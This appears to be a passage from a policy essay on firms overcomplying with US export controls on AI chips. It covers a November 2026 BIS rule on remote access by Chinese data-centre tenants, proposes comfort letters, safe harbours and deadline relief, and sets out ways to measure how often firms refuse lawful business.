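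Smith and Poplin want more of these tours, along with clearer explanations when sanctions begin, broader humanitarian exemptions, and comfort letters assuring firms that a transaction is lawful. They credit official outreach with helping Russian wheat exports recover in 2022, but this is weak evidence because harvests and prices also affect exports.

Afghanistan is a better example of what letters can do. When the Taliban took power in 2021, banks began treating the whole country as if it were under sanctions. OFAC wrote to Western Union, MoneyGram and other financial institutions to confirm that they could still send personal remittances there. Smith and Poplin note that no statute prevents OFAC from writing such letters, though it has been reluctant to. A letter limits what officials can do if the facts turn out to be different.

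The government could send data-centre lenders a letter confirming that they may finance an operator whose Chinese tenants are below the threshold. This would remove the fear of penalties, but lenders could still lose money if a later rule drove those tenants away. A licence lasting as long as the loan would reassure lenders more, though it would constrain the government for years.

Other governments can try to stop their companies from following American rules. The EU has a blocking statute for some US sanctions, but it may make overcompliance worse, because a company that leaves a whole market can hide its reason more easily than one that drops only sanctioned customers. Russia made departing companies pay a "voluntary contribution", but Verdier points out that the prospect of such measures may make firms leave sooner. A blocking law would also be risky for Malaysia, because BIS has threatened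 import restrictions against countries that tolerate evasion.

### Where the November 2026 rule invites wider refusals

Counting chips across "linked data centres" is likely to cause refusals, because ordinary cloud companies often run several sites as one system. An operator that rents 40 H100s to Chinese tenants at each of 20 linked sites has a total of 800, which is above the threshold, though no single site comes close. A chip seller cannot easily see how a customer's sites are connected, so it has a reason to refuse any operator with several sites and a Chinese tenant.

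BIS could count sites together only when their connections are fast enough to train one model across them. That would protect many ordinary operators, but it would also let a large Chinese company spread the work of answering users' questions over many sites. BIS would have to decide whether to control that use.

BIS's statements about past remote access may do more damage than the new limits. BIS describes the rule as stopping firms from evading "existing restrictions", which implies that some earlier renting was improper, yet its earlier opinions suggested that it was not. The think tank IAPS wrote in *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)* that the controls "do not clearly reach" rented computing power, and Latham & Watkins (2026) say that many people saw a gap in BIS's authority.

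If earlier rentals did break the law, the chips involved could be a problem for anyone who now finances or services them. BIS normally has five years to bring a case, so a lender might worry about a data centre's 2026 tenants until 2031. The lender may find it easier to avoid any operator that has ever had a large Chinese tenant. BIS could fix this by promising not to penalise rentals before 19 November that were consistent with its published opinions, unless the operator knew about smuggling or a prohibited military use. BIS would lose some possible cases, but punishing firms that relied on its opinions would make all its other opinions less useful.

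The 90-day deadline is also tight, because operators already above the threshold must have a licence, not just a pending application, by 17 February 2027. The executive order allows BIS 90 days to decide, so an application it registered on 5 December could wait until 5 March. In that case, the operator would have to stop serving its tenants for more than two weeks or risk unspecified "future export restrictions". Some operators will probably end contracts that BIS would have approved. Letting operators keep serving tenants while BIS considers applications made by the deadline would solve this, though weak applicants would then gain from applying just before the deadline.

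Companies have until 19 January to suggest such changes, but BIS may not act on them quickly. According to GAO, BIS answered comments on its October 2022 rule a year later. It answered some comments on the October 2023 rules in April 2024 and was still reviewing the rest in October 2024. At that speed, any change to the text would come long after the February deadline. BIS could publish answers to common questions much sooner, starting with how to tell whether sites are linked.

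The Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule. A fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations said, "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS" (Stan (2026), in *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*). Companies normally ask BIS what its rules mean, and they may trust its answers less when other officials wrote the rule.

### Using anticipation on purpose

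An agency could exploit firms' tendency to overreact. Instead of spending months on a rule, officials could call a few suppliers, brief a newspaper or warn in a speech that a product is "under review". Firms would refuse sales, including sales abroad that the agency would struggle to control, and officials could later drop the idea without repealing anything. Verdier cites commentators who believe that US sanctions officials already keep their rules ambiguous for this purpose. BIS's record on chips is mixed. It has warned firms that the rules would catch up with them, but it has also published answers and exceptions that narrowed its rules.

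Officials who steer firms with hints rather than rules avoid most of the checks on their agency. The public has no text to comment on, Congress may not know what officials have said, and a refused customer has no government decision to challenge. A Singaporean start-up with a Chinese founder could lose every supplier without learning why. Officials could also favour companies they like, and no outsider could tell. Hints can also fail to limit Chinese access, because Chinese buyers hear them too and may stockpile.

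In a more accountable version, BIS would announce publicly that it is considering a control on a named product. It could ask suppliers to hold their sales at last year's rate for up to six months and confirm that those sales remain lawful. The request could expire automatically if no rule follows. This would prevent some stockpiling and leave a record that Congress could examine. It would work only where one or two firms control the supply, and those firms would still lose sales because of a rule that might never be issued.

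### How to measure overcompliance

To tell whether any of these measures helped, BIS would need to know how often firms refuse lawful business, and how much that business is worth. Licence data are a good place to start. BIS expected about 100 more applications a year under its H200 rule, so a much smaller number might mean firms were not bothering to apply. It could also mean buyers had lost interest, so BIS would have to ask some of the firms that did not apply why they didn't.

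If data centres in Malaysia and Singapore had to list their Chinese users twice a year, much as H200 applicants already do when they apply, BIS could see whether small Chinese tenants were disappearing. But the extra reporting would give operators another reason to avoid Chinese tenants.

Surveys can identify sales that firms refuse without ever applying for a licence. GAO should run one rather than BIS, because few firms want to discuss borderline sales with the agency that might penalise them. It could ask a representative sample of firms how many sales they refused in the past quarter, whether each sale needed a licence and why they refused it. Answers should be anonymous, especially since a written admission could expose a firm to a lawsuit in China.

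Researchers could also test firms' behaviour by sending neoclouds matching requests to rent 50 chips, half from a company with a Chinese parent and half from one with a Japanese parent, and comparing the refusal rates. If 100 operators received each kind of request, and 50 per cent refused the Chinese-owned company while 20 per cent refused the Japanese-owned one, the 30-point gap would have a margin of error of about 13 points. That is precise enough to show that small Chinese-owned tenants face a real barrier. Repeating the test after BIS published new guidance would show whether the guidance had helped.

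For physical goods, officials could track exports that need no licence, such as older chips, to see whether they fall when BIS tightens rules on advanced chips. Customs codes are too broad for this, so officials would need shipment records sorted by BIS's own classification numbers. They should compare American suppliers with foreign ones selling similar goods, because a shift by Chinese buyers to domestic chips would reduce sales for both. If only the American suppliers' sales fell, overcompliance would be a likely cause, but officials would still have to check that Chinese buyers had not dropped American suppliers first.
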